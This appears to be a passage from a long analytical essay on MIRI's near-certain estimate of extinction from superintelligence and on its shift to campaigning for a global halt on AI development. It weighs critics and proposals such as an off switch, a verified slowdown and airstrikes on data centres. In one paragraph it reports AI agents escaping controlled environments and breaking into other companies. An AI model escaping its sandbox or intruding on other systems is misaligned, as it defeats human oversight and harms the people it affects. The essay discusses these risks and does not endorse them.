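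Yudkowsky's rule for untested plans would give Karnofsky's hopeful picture almost no chance, and Karnofsky himself says it is easy to name ways it might fail. But he relies on several possibilities rather than one scheme, and the rule supports near-certainty only if they would all fail together. His hopes also concern AIs near the human level, where MIRI's argument is weakest. They leave less room for the estimate to be wrong about what follows, since he accepts that far stronger AI might arrive only months later. He thinks that could still be enough time for human-level AIs to do a lot of useful work.

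### Disagreement among people who know the arguments

Researchers who have studied the same arguments for years give very different estimates. Even the five MIRI researchers in Bensinger's 2021 survey gave estimates from 66% to 98%. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* recommends giving Yudkowsky's opinion no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. If four such people put ruin at 99%, 90%, 50% and 20%, the ordinary average would be about 65%, and averaging their log odds would give about 79%. Both results are alarming but not close to certainty.

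In a comment on the "death with dignity" post, Bensinger, who has a very high opinion of Yudkowsky's thinking, called him "some guy who can be wrong about things". Bensinger noted that most people who work full-time on alignment give a far lower probability of ruin, and that founders are more easily mistaken in a young field than in an established science. Pessimism was still common among safety researchers in early 2026, but *Have we already lost?* (2026) concludes that we have not, although its author had become gloomier about the field's plans.

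Yudkowsky tells people to decide by working out what is true, and has little patience with averaging opinions. That advice is reasonable for someone who can judge the arguments, but it helps less when people who can judge them disagree.

Harms gives a better reason for not averaging. He says MIRI's pessimism comes from years of searching for solutions and finding none, and that critics know almost nothing about that experience. Someone who has seen fifty ideas fail probably knows something a reader of the final argument doesn't. But Christiano has spent years on the problem too, and Longterm Wiki quotes his complaint that Yudkowsky bases his confidence largely on his own experience.

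It is possible to estimate roughly how much that experience should count. Suppose that even if the field could solve alignment in time, a group as small as MIRI would have had an 80% chance of failing, and that if the field couldn't, MIRI was certain to fail. Someone who started with even odds should respond to MIRI's failure by raising the chance that the problem is out of reach to

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.56, or 56%.

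Ten independent failures of this kind would raise it to about 90%, but they would count for much less if they had a shared cause. The reader who made the comparison with physics before relativity noted that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity before Einstein, but never took the last step because they were so committed to the old notions of space and time. If the few people who have tried to solve alignment share a similar mistake, an outsider may learn hardly more from ten failures than from one. The reader also thought that such progress often looks from outside like one person doing something odd, until the results appear and everyone understands.

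A MIRI staff member said in the same discussion that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had never flatly called alignment extremely difficult and might be less surprised by a breakthrough. Some others at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares. MIRI's leaders can therefore allow for a breakthrough, as long as they expect it to come too late.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could be so sure this far ahead about how hard alignment is, but still estimated about a 50% chance of doom from failed alignment and a 50% chance of doom even if alignment succeeds, for a total of about 75%. (Doom here includes losing most of the future's potential value.) Long arguments about machines that don't exist deserve some distrust, whether they are arguments for catastrophe or for everything being fine, because nobody can check the early steps against results before relying on the later ones.

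How much to distrust one's own reasoning is a matter of judgement. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives a 42.22% chance of doom based on the author's reasoning alone, but settles on 17.42% overall. Giving that reasoning a third of the weight and assuming a 5% risk otherwise would produce about the same result. The overall estimate had recently gone up, mostly because the author had decided to discount that reasoning less.

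Harms doesn't ask readers to share MIRI's confidence. He says the book argues that everyone *will* die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He thinks a non-expert who becomes as pessimistic as the authors after reading one short book has made a mistake. This is sensible, but it means the public case for near-certainty is weaker than the authors' private one.

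### What would change the estimate

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that nobody could prove Yudkowsky and Soares's story false. Strictly speaking, their book's main claim would be proved wrong if a company built a superintelligence with present methods and it harmed nobody. But nobody should want to run that test, so it matters whether any earlier evidence would count against the claim.

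MIRI's leaders and staff have named some, including the sudden rise in human competence that would make Soares abandon most of his confidence. The MIRI staff member quoted above agreed that if real progress on alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI believes, everyone, including MIRI, should trust MIRI's other opinions less and listen more to the organisations that judged better. This person would also be much less eager for government intervention if they dropped the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

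According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and Soares also think people should become more intelligent before they attempt technical alignment, so smarter researchers might improve the odds. One reader objected that biological enhancement would take decades to generations. Another replied that scientists already know enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is true, the resulting children would need about twenty years to become researchers.

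None of these statements includes a measurable result that would bring the estimate down to, say, 50%, so it is hard to know what MIRI would accept as real progress. Bentham's Bulldog had argued that existing AI models are friendly. Harms disputes this, citing chatbots that have behaved badly, and says he would not believe today's models were aligned even if everything seemed fine. He thinks they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. That follows from MIRI's theory, since good behaviour in a weak system may not carry over to a strong one. But if bad behaviour makes misalignment more likely, good behaviour has to make it at least a little less likely, even if MIRI considers the evidence weak.

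MIRI has announced one general revision of its outlook, in January 2024, when it said the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. It had become more hopeful about political action because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than it had expected. But it had lost some hope for a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, making it seem more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few further advances. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

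The new hope is about whether somebody will build superintelligence with present methods. MIRI still expects the same outcome if somebody does. Soares makes this distinction too in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book. He calls early conversations with officials in Washington promising and thinks that speaking openly about extinction was increasingly effective by that summer, but he repeats that if the companies reach superintelligence, everyone dies.

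Yudkowsky held to that claim in a debate in January 2026, according to an unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). The summary reports that he predicted everyone will die if anyone builds a "black-box" superintelligence, one whose workings people can't see. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the same panel, thought that several layers of imperfect defences might be enough.

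## From near-certain failure to the call for a halt

In 2022 Yudkowsky did not believe that AI developers could save anyone by holding back. In the "death with dignity" post he assumed that if one laboratory stopped, another would destroy the world a little later. In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI also hosts on its site, he argued that even if all the leading developers stopped together, they would only gain time, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expected that two years after the first developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it, followed by weaker and weaker groups.

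He allowed that restraint would remove the deadline, but only if progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. In 2022 he gave this exception half a sentence, but within two years MIRI had made such a halt the centre of its policy. Its leaders had changed their minds about whether governments might bring one about, but they had not found a mistake in the argument against restraint.

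### What changed in 2023

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky responded in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He thought six months was far too short. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought it might well take 30 years or more to make a superhuman AI safe, even if "safe" means only that somebody survives.

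He also said friends had told him that when people outside the industry first hear about the danger, they often reply that maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was a saner reaction than any he had met in 20 years of talking to people inside the industry.

In the article he demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. They would lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He said he might exempt AIs trained only on problems in biology, without any text from the internet, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

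According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The response surprised MIRI's leaders. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon attributes the change of strategy to the public and official response and to MIRI's fading hope of a technical solution in time. As well as the TIME article, he cites a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

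Bourgon writes that until then MIRI had placed much more hope in using an aligned AI to stop everyone else than in a treaty, because a treaty would obviously be difficult to pass and enforce. Those difficulties remained, but they had come to look smaller than the difficulty of aligning an AI in time.

### What MIRI asks governments to do

In the January 2024 update, Bourgon says MIRI's main objective is an agreement between the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

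If governments aren't ready for that, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch". This means the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or to impose an indefinite moratorium, if they later decide they need one. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI (2024) called the off switch "a less dramatic request", but it also said in the same document that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies people are willing to discuss seriously.

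Yudkowsky and Soares want people to use a halt to make humans more intelligent, either by enhancing them biologically or by copying human brains into computers. One reason Soares gives is that officials would find it very hard to judge when an alignment method was good enough to end the halt. They could tell much more easily whether an enhancement programme was working, and a mistake would be less dangerous.

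By December 2024 MIRI described an extinction-level catastrophe as "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. Its new technical governance team then worked out what a suspension would involve, and in May 2025 it published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four possible futures. One resembles today's light regulation, and in another, countries use sabotage and threats to slow each other's AI development. The team judged that every future except "Off Switch and Halt" carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and it urged American national security officials to build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and to prepare for international agreements.

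Yudkowsky and Soares called for a worldwide stop in their book that September, and MIRI put a tentative draft treaty on the book's website at the same time. Scher (2025) had just outlined the plan in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, citing arms control treaties as a model. Under the plan, an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some kinds of research.

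A fuller version followed in November. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today. They add that progress in AI could make it less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short version for the general reader, calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. This is a weaker claim than the book's "almost certainly", because someone who put the risk at 60% could agree with it.

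MIRI isn't always consistent about how much AI development should stop. On its website, it calls for a halt to "AI development altogether" until somebody solves alignment. In an October 2026 interview covered in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026), Soares asked governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and wanted researchers to work on specialised systems for uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. His proposal is closer to the draft agreement, which restricts large training runs and particular kinds of research.

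MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes some of the organisation's current work. MIRI published an article in *The Hill* urging the US government to lead a global halt, and it started AI StopWatch, a daily news service. The service also covers jobs, privacy and robots because MIRI hopes that people who come for those subjects will become more open to its views on extinction. In the autumn MIRI published a policy piece by Aaron Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky all endorsed on the organisation's behalf, despite their earlier disagreements about research.

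### A halt or a slower pace

In 2026 many people inside the AI companies also began to call for restraint, though usually not for a halt. In July more than a thousand employees signed a statement to the US government calling for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic, and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces the statement in his newsletter.

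In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reproduces a count from 28 July of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). A much larger share of the best-known names had signed. He distinguishes having the means to slow down from actually slowing down, and the signatories ask only for the means. Their request is therefore closer to MIRI's off switch than to its halt. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a comment that describes the signatories as people who want better chatbots, doctors and science, but don't want superintelligence in 2027.

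The calls grew louder over the summer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began escaping from controlled environments at OpenAI in May and were breaking into other companies by July. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes as a call for a global slowdown.

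The most developed rival plan that year called for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, a proponent, who wants the final stage of development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Companies in several countries would keep building stronger systems throughout, slowly and under supervision.

| Proposal | What it asks for | What happens to superintelligence |
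|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | A worldwide stop to large training runs and some research, with no fixed end | Nobody builds it until people know how to do so safely |
| MIRI's off switch | The means to impose a halt later | Depends on whether governments use the switch |
| The employees' statement | Tools for slowing automated AI development | Depends on how governments and companies use the tools |
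| The verified slowdown | Slower development that the United States and China can check | Companies build it over perhaps ten years |

Some campaigners want a ban rather than a slowdown. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He runs ControlAI, a separate organisation that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI alone. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to that effect on 8 September, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a similar one in the United States.

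Miotti's claim is too strong unless alignment is very far away. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in one year and the slowdown stretches this to ten. The slowdown would prevent catastrophe if alignment needs eight more years of work, but would only delay it if alignment needs thirty. So a person has to be nearly sure that alignment will take longer than any realistic slowdown before concluding that a slowdown is worthless. MIRI's leaders are nearly sure of this, but most signers of the employees' statement probably are not.

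If Christiano is right that people will learn a great deal from each slightly stronger system, a slower pace also has the advantage of letting them keep learning, while a halt would stop the learning along with the danger. One critic of MIRI's draft agreement thought it would be worse to pause for 30 years and then race through the final stage than to proceed slowly from the start. A defender replied that anyone who could choose to go slowly today could also do so after the halt. This is right as long as the countries that agreed to stop can still agree on how to restart, with whatever computers they have by then.

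Soares also distrusts the companies' motives. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* quotes his complaint that an earlier essay by Amodei had five large sections on AI's benefits and on keeping democracies in the lead, and one throwaway line about losing control of AI. Amadori worries that if one group of countries tries to stay ahead, everyone will still cut corners to win, and whoever is losing will have a reason to attack before the leaders gain a decisive advantage. This is a good objection to a slowdown by one side only, but a weaker one to a slowdown that both the United States and China can verify.

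### Survival with and without a halt

MIRI recommends a campaign that it expects to fail, which sounds odd until the campaign is compared with the alternatives. Let S₀ be the chance of survival without a halt, S₁ the chance with one, and *c* the chance that a campaign brings one about. If a failed campaign does no harm,

P(survival) = (1 − c) × S₀ + c × S₁.

Take someone who gives humanity a 2% chance without a halt and a 50% chance with one. A campaign with only a 5% chance of success then gives

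0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.044, or 4.4%.

The campaign will almost certainly fail, and yet it more than doubles the chance of survival. Someone who gives humanity an 80% chance without a halt gets the opposite result from the same campaign:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.785, or 78.5%.

| Survival without a halt | Survival with a halt | Survival with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 4.4% |
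| 2% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 50% | 78.5% |
| 80% | 95% | 80.8% |

The optimist in the third row holds the rather unusual view that a halt would make survival *less* likely, perhaps because it could lead to war or tyranny, or because advanced AI would have protected people from some other disaster. An optimist who thinks more research time would help belongs in the fourth row, and also has a reason to support the campaign. Whether a halt improves the odds depends on which of S₀ and S₁ is larger, not on whether S₀ is close to zero.

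MIRI relies on this when it addresses governments about its agreement. It notes that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and asks how a government should respond even if the risk is "only" that high. A government that accepts the figure should want a halt if it believes the total risk under a halt, including any new dangers the halt creates, would be below 10%.

The second row shows a difficulty for the most pessimistic, because a halt does not itself align AI. If people would probably fail at alignment even after decades of extra work, S₁ is also low and the campaign achieves little. MIRI needs to be much more hopeful about a world with a halt than about one without, which helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares are interested in making people more intelligent.

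The formula also separates Bourgon's two causes. The campaign adds c × (S₁ − S₀) to the chance of survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S₁ is 50% and that somebody at MIRI in 2022 would have put S₀ at 3% and *c* at 0.1%. The campaign would then have added about 0.05 percentage points. If S₀ alone drops to 1%, that figure barely changes. If *c* alone rises to 2%, the campaign adds about one point, twenty times as much. Growing despair about alignment could not by itself have made a halt worth campaigning for. It made research look like a worse use of MIRI's people and money, so policy work replaced much of the research instead of being added to it.

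The estimate matters more if a failed campaign can do harm, for example by discrediting people who worry about AI or turning governments against safety research. When the chance of survival is only 2%, failure can't lower it much. Even if failure cut it in half, to 1%, the campaign in the first row would still raise it overall, to about 3.5%. For someone who puts survival at 50% without a halt and 80% with one, the same campaign raises the chance of survival by 1.5 points if failure is harmless, but does more harm than good if failure lowers that chance from 50% to 48%. A moderate pessimist therefore has to worry about side effects that MIRI's leaders can ignore.

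Soares thinks people can leave the exact numbers until later. In Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he compares humanity to passengers in a bus heading for a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he says, but it is common sense to stop before discussing the odds. The argument is persuasive for a bus because stopping one sacrifices almost nothing, whereas stopping AI would mean giving up a good deal more.

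### What a halt could cost

The most obvious drawback of a halt is that it delays whatever good an aligned superintelligence would do. Bourgon takes this seriously too. A rough calculation shows how high the risk of ruin must be to justify the delay.

Assume, generously to those in a hurry, that an aligned superintelligence would immediately put an end to death from disease and old age. About 60 million people die every year, so a halt of 30 years, the length of time that Yudkowsky suggested in TIME, would cost roughly 1.8 billion of the 8 billion people now alive. Without the halt, S₀ × 8 billion people live to see the benefits. With it, S₁ × 6.2 billion do. If S₁ is 95%, the halt comes out ahead whenever

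S₀ < 0.95 × 6.2 / 8 = 0.74, or 74%.

The halt is therefore justified for someone who puts the risk of ruin at 30%, but not for someone who puts it at 10%. The calculation is biased against a halt, because it ignores future generations and counts dying at 85 as no better than being killed by an AI. Correcting for either would lower the risk needed to justify stopping. So near-certainty isn't needed to justify a delay of decades, though it makes the decision much easier.

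In the TIME article, Yudkowsky asked governments to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built one, and to fear a shooting conflict less than a violation of the moratorium. He also wanted them to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and wanted allied nuclear powers to run "some risk" of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

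He was proposing a policy for governments, not an attack on anyone in particular, and later explained that he had not meant that they should use nuclear weapons. Defenders pointed out that states already treat the spread of nuclear weapons in much this way. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor without setting off a wider war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China does, so the precedent offers little reassurance about bombing a data centre there.

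One reader of the article thought its policy made sense for a person more than 99% sure of doom and was madness for anyone below 20%. Another answered that even a 15% risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. A reply to that asked how likely the bombing of a Chinese data centre was to start a large nuclear war, and how much of the risk from AGI the strategy would remove. A simple formula shows how the two answers combine. Let *q* be the chance that the data centre would lead to a superintelligence if left alone, *r* the chance that this would bring ruin, *w* the chance that an airstrike starts a nuclear war, and *k* the share of humanity the war would kill. Counting deaths only, and assuming that the strike works, it is worth making when

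q × r > w × k.

Suppose the war would kill half of humanity and the data centre has a 5% chance of producing a superintelligence. If a superintelligence is 99% likely to cause ruin, the strike is justified as long as the chance of war is below about 10%. If ruin is only 10% likely, the chance of war has to be below 1%. Near-certainty of ruin therefore justifies about ten times the risk of nuclear war in this case, but it is not sufficient to justify a strike. If the data centre has only a 0.1% chance of producing a superintelligence, even a person who is 99% sure of ruin should refuse to strike once the chance of war passes 0.2%.

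Yudkowsky's defenders have two answers. The first is that nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas he expects none after an AI catastrophe, so anyone who cares about future generations should accept more risk than the formula allows. The second is that a threat can be worth making even when carrying it out would do more harm than good. NATO members promise to fight for one another, although a nuclear war would be far worse than the loss of any one member, because the promise makes an invasion less likely. This second argument works only if the other side believes the threat, and a government that thinks the danger from AI is a Western invention may not.

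A sympathetic reader asked what right an agreement among NATO members would give them to bomb China, or, if China signed too, what right the signatories would have to bomb Russia. No estimate of ruin can settle that question. Yudkowsky did not explain how many countries must agree before the moratorium becomes a law instead of a threat from the strong to the weak. Soares's more recent proposal partly answers the question, because the two countries most able to resist enforcement would be the ones carrying it out. He told Exame that an agreement between the United States and China alone would be enough to keep any company or other country from going ahead, if both treated advanced chips like the material for nuclear bombs, with known locations and international monitoring.

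### Dissent over the strategy

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme (Stewart, 2024, *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*), disagreed with the change in a footnote to Bourgon's update. She accepted that MIRI could contribute to public communication in the short term, but thought its greater strength was research and wanted it to hire more people for experimental work.

She saw an unmet need for technical evidence, preferably from experiments, addressed to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers inside the laboratories. She thought philosophical arguments for the general public were less useful. She also wanted MIRI to work on safety standards, including the unsolved problem of what regulators should measure. She expected more from persuading laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation within one to three years.

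Events have partly supported her. Almost three years later no government had agreed to a halt, and some of the most notable support for slowing down came from inside the laboratories. But people there seem to have responded mostly to the speed of progress and a series of frightening incidents, not to the kind of research she recommended. It is hard to know whether more of that research would have moved them sooner.

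The disagreement also depends less on the probability of ruin than it may appear to. Thiergart proposed research that supports regulation, so a person could fully share Yudkowsky's estimate and still think she was right about how MIRI could be most useful.

A reader of the update warned that if MIRI put all its effort into saying that alignment is hard, and the field then appeared to make progress over the next few years, MIRI and its allies could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings about AI. The progress would not have to be real, because most people can't tell real progress from fake. Another comment extended the worry to everyone who wants a pause, since MIRI's mistakes could discredit them by association. The commenter, who put the chance of doom at about 75%, thought that more than enough to justify something like a pause.

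The MIRI staff member who replied was willing to take the risk, because the policy assumes that nobody will solve alignment in time. But MIRI also relied on weaker claims. Officials can easily confirm that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leaders of the field see a serious chance of failure. They would find it much harder to confirm that a solution is generations away. MIRI could therefore emphasise the weaker claims in public without hiding the stronger one.

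This answers part of the warning. A statement to officials that alignment is unsolved would still be true after the field made some progress, but the same progress would make MIRI look foolish if it had told them the field has no hope of solving alignment in time. The title of the 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much closer to the second statement.

Later in the exchange, the staff member showed how much the call for a halt depends on technical pessimism. If people could safely use an AI for a concrete task like building nanotechnology, even if they could not yet trust it with humanity's deepest values, the staff member would want them to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. The staff member would not give up any of that plan's chance of success to make an international agreement more likely. *AGI Ruin* calls this kind of intervention a pivotal act. MIRI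 prefers a treaty because it believes nobody can control the AI that a pivotal act requires, not because it thinks treaties are the better way to run the world.

For the same reason, the staff member did not want warnings to governments to focus on people misusing AI. A government that believes its enemies could control a superintelligence will conclude that it could control one too, and will try to build one first.

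Others worried that MIRI was discouraging other researchers. One commenter thought its apparent surrender had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Another said it had been demoralising, but did not blame MIRI for stopping after a serious attempt, and meant to carry on regardless. Discouraging people does little harm if the solutions really are out of reach, but if MIRI is wrong, it may have driven away some of the people the field needed most.

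### Whether a halt could last, and how it would end

The reasons Yudkowsky gave in 2022 for calling restraint futile are now the main objections to his own policy. Chips are still widespread, and algorithms have continued to improve. In December 2025 MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that the computing power needed to match an existing level of AI ability might be falling 60-fold every year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,700 next year and fewer than 30 the year after. Inspectors who can find a building with 100,000 chips in it would have a much harder time finding 30.

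Those improvements came from a large industry that was free to do research, so a ban would presumably slow them a great deal. That is why the draft agreement restricts research as well as training. But research is harder to police than data centres, since a small group can do a lot of it on ordinary computers. Scher acknowledges in his talk that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from the dangerous kind. These problems make it less likely that one agreement could last the several decades MIRI thinks people may need, though an agreement that held for only ten years would still give people useful extra time.

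Countries might also refuse to join. The governance team treats this as a common objection and has answered it separately. MIRI compiles statements by Chinese officials that it reads as evidence of China's willingness to cooperate. These statements are encouraging, but a government can make them without being prepared to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

MIRI's pessimism is also in tension with its policy. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* identifies the weaknesses of people and societies as an underappreciated premise of MIRI's position, one that its author took a surprisingly long time to notice. Soares doubts that humanity is competent enough to build AI safely, but an indefinite worldwide ban on a profitable technology would also require a great deal of competence.

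MIRI can reply that a ban is the easier task, because switching off a data centre doesn't require understanding the inside of an AI. Governments can also learn from a treaty's early failures, for instance by tightening inspections after they catch a cheat, but they get no second chance with a misaligned superintelligence. The reply is convincing as long as governments catch violations early, because they could not recover from one that went undetected until somebody had built a superintelligence.

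Critics also have the opposite fear, that a brief pause for safety research could gradually become a permanent ban and people would lose everything superintelligence might have given them. One supporter of a pause answers that no realistic global pause would have a fixed length. It would end when the world agreed to end it, either because people thought AI was safe or because they had decided to accept the risk. MIRI's draft agreement sets up an international body that can change the rules, so the agreement has a procedure for ending the halt, but no test that an AI or an alignment method must pass.

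The drafters say they prepared for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Even if somebody solved it quickly, they would also want time to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Each of these reasons makes sense by itself, but together they make it harder to say when the halt should end. A government that joined only to avoid extinction might want to leave once that danger had passed, while others were still dealing with unemployment.

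Soares's plan to enhance humans first was meant to make the decision easier, but readers of the update doubted that it would. Several objected to copying brains into computers because whoever owned the computer would have absolute power over the person running on it, and could torture or endlessly copy them. Another pointed out that a copied mind would itself be a superintelligence if it ran very fast and its makers kept improving it, and might be just as dangerous. Biological enhancement avoids both problems, but a halt that waits for it would have to last until the enhanced children had grown up, and governments would then have to trust those adults' judgement about whether to end the halt.
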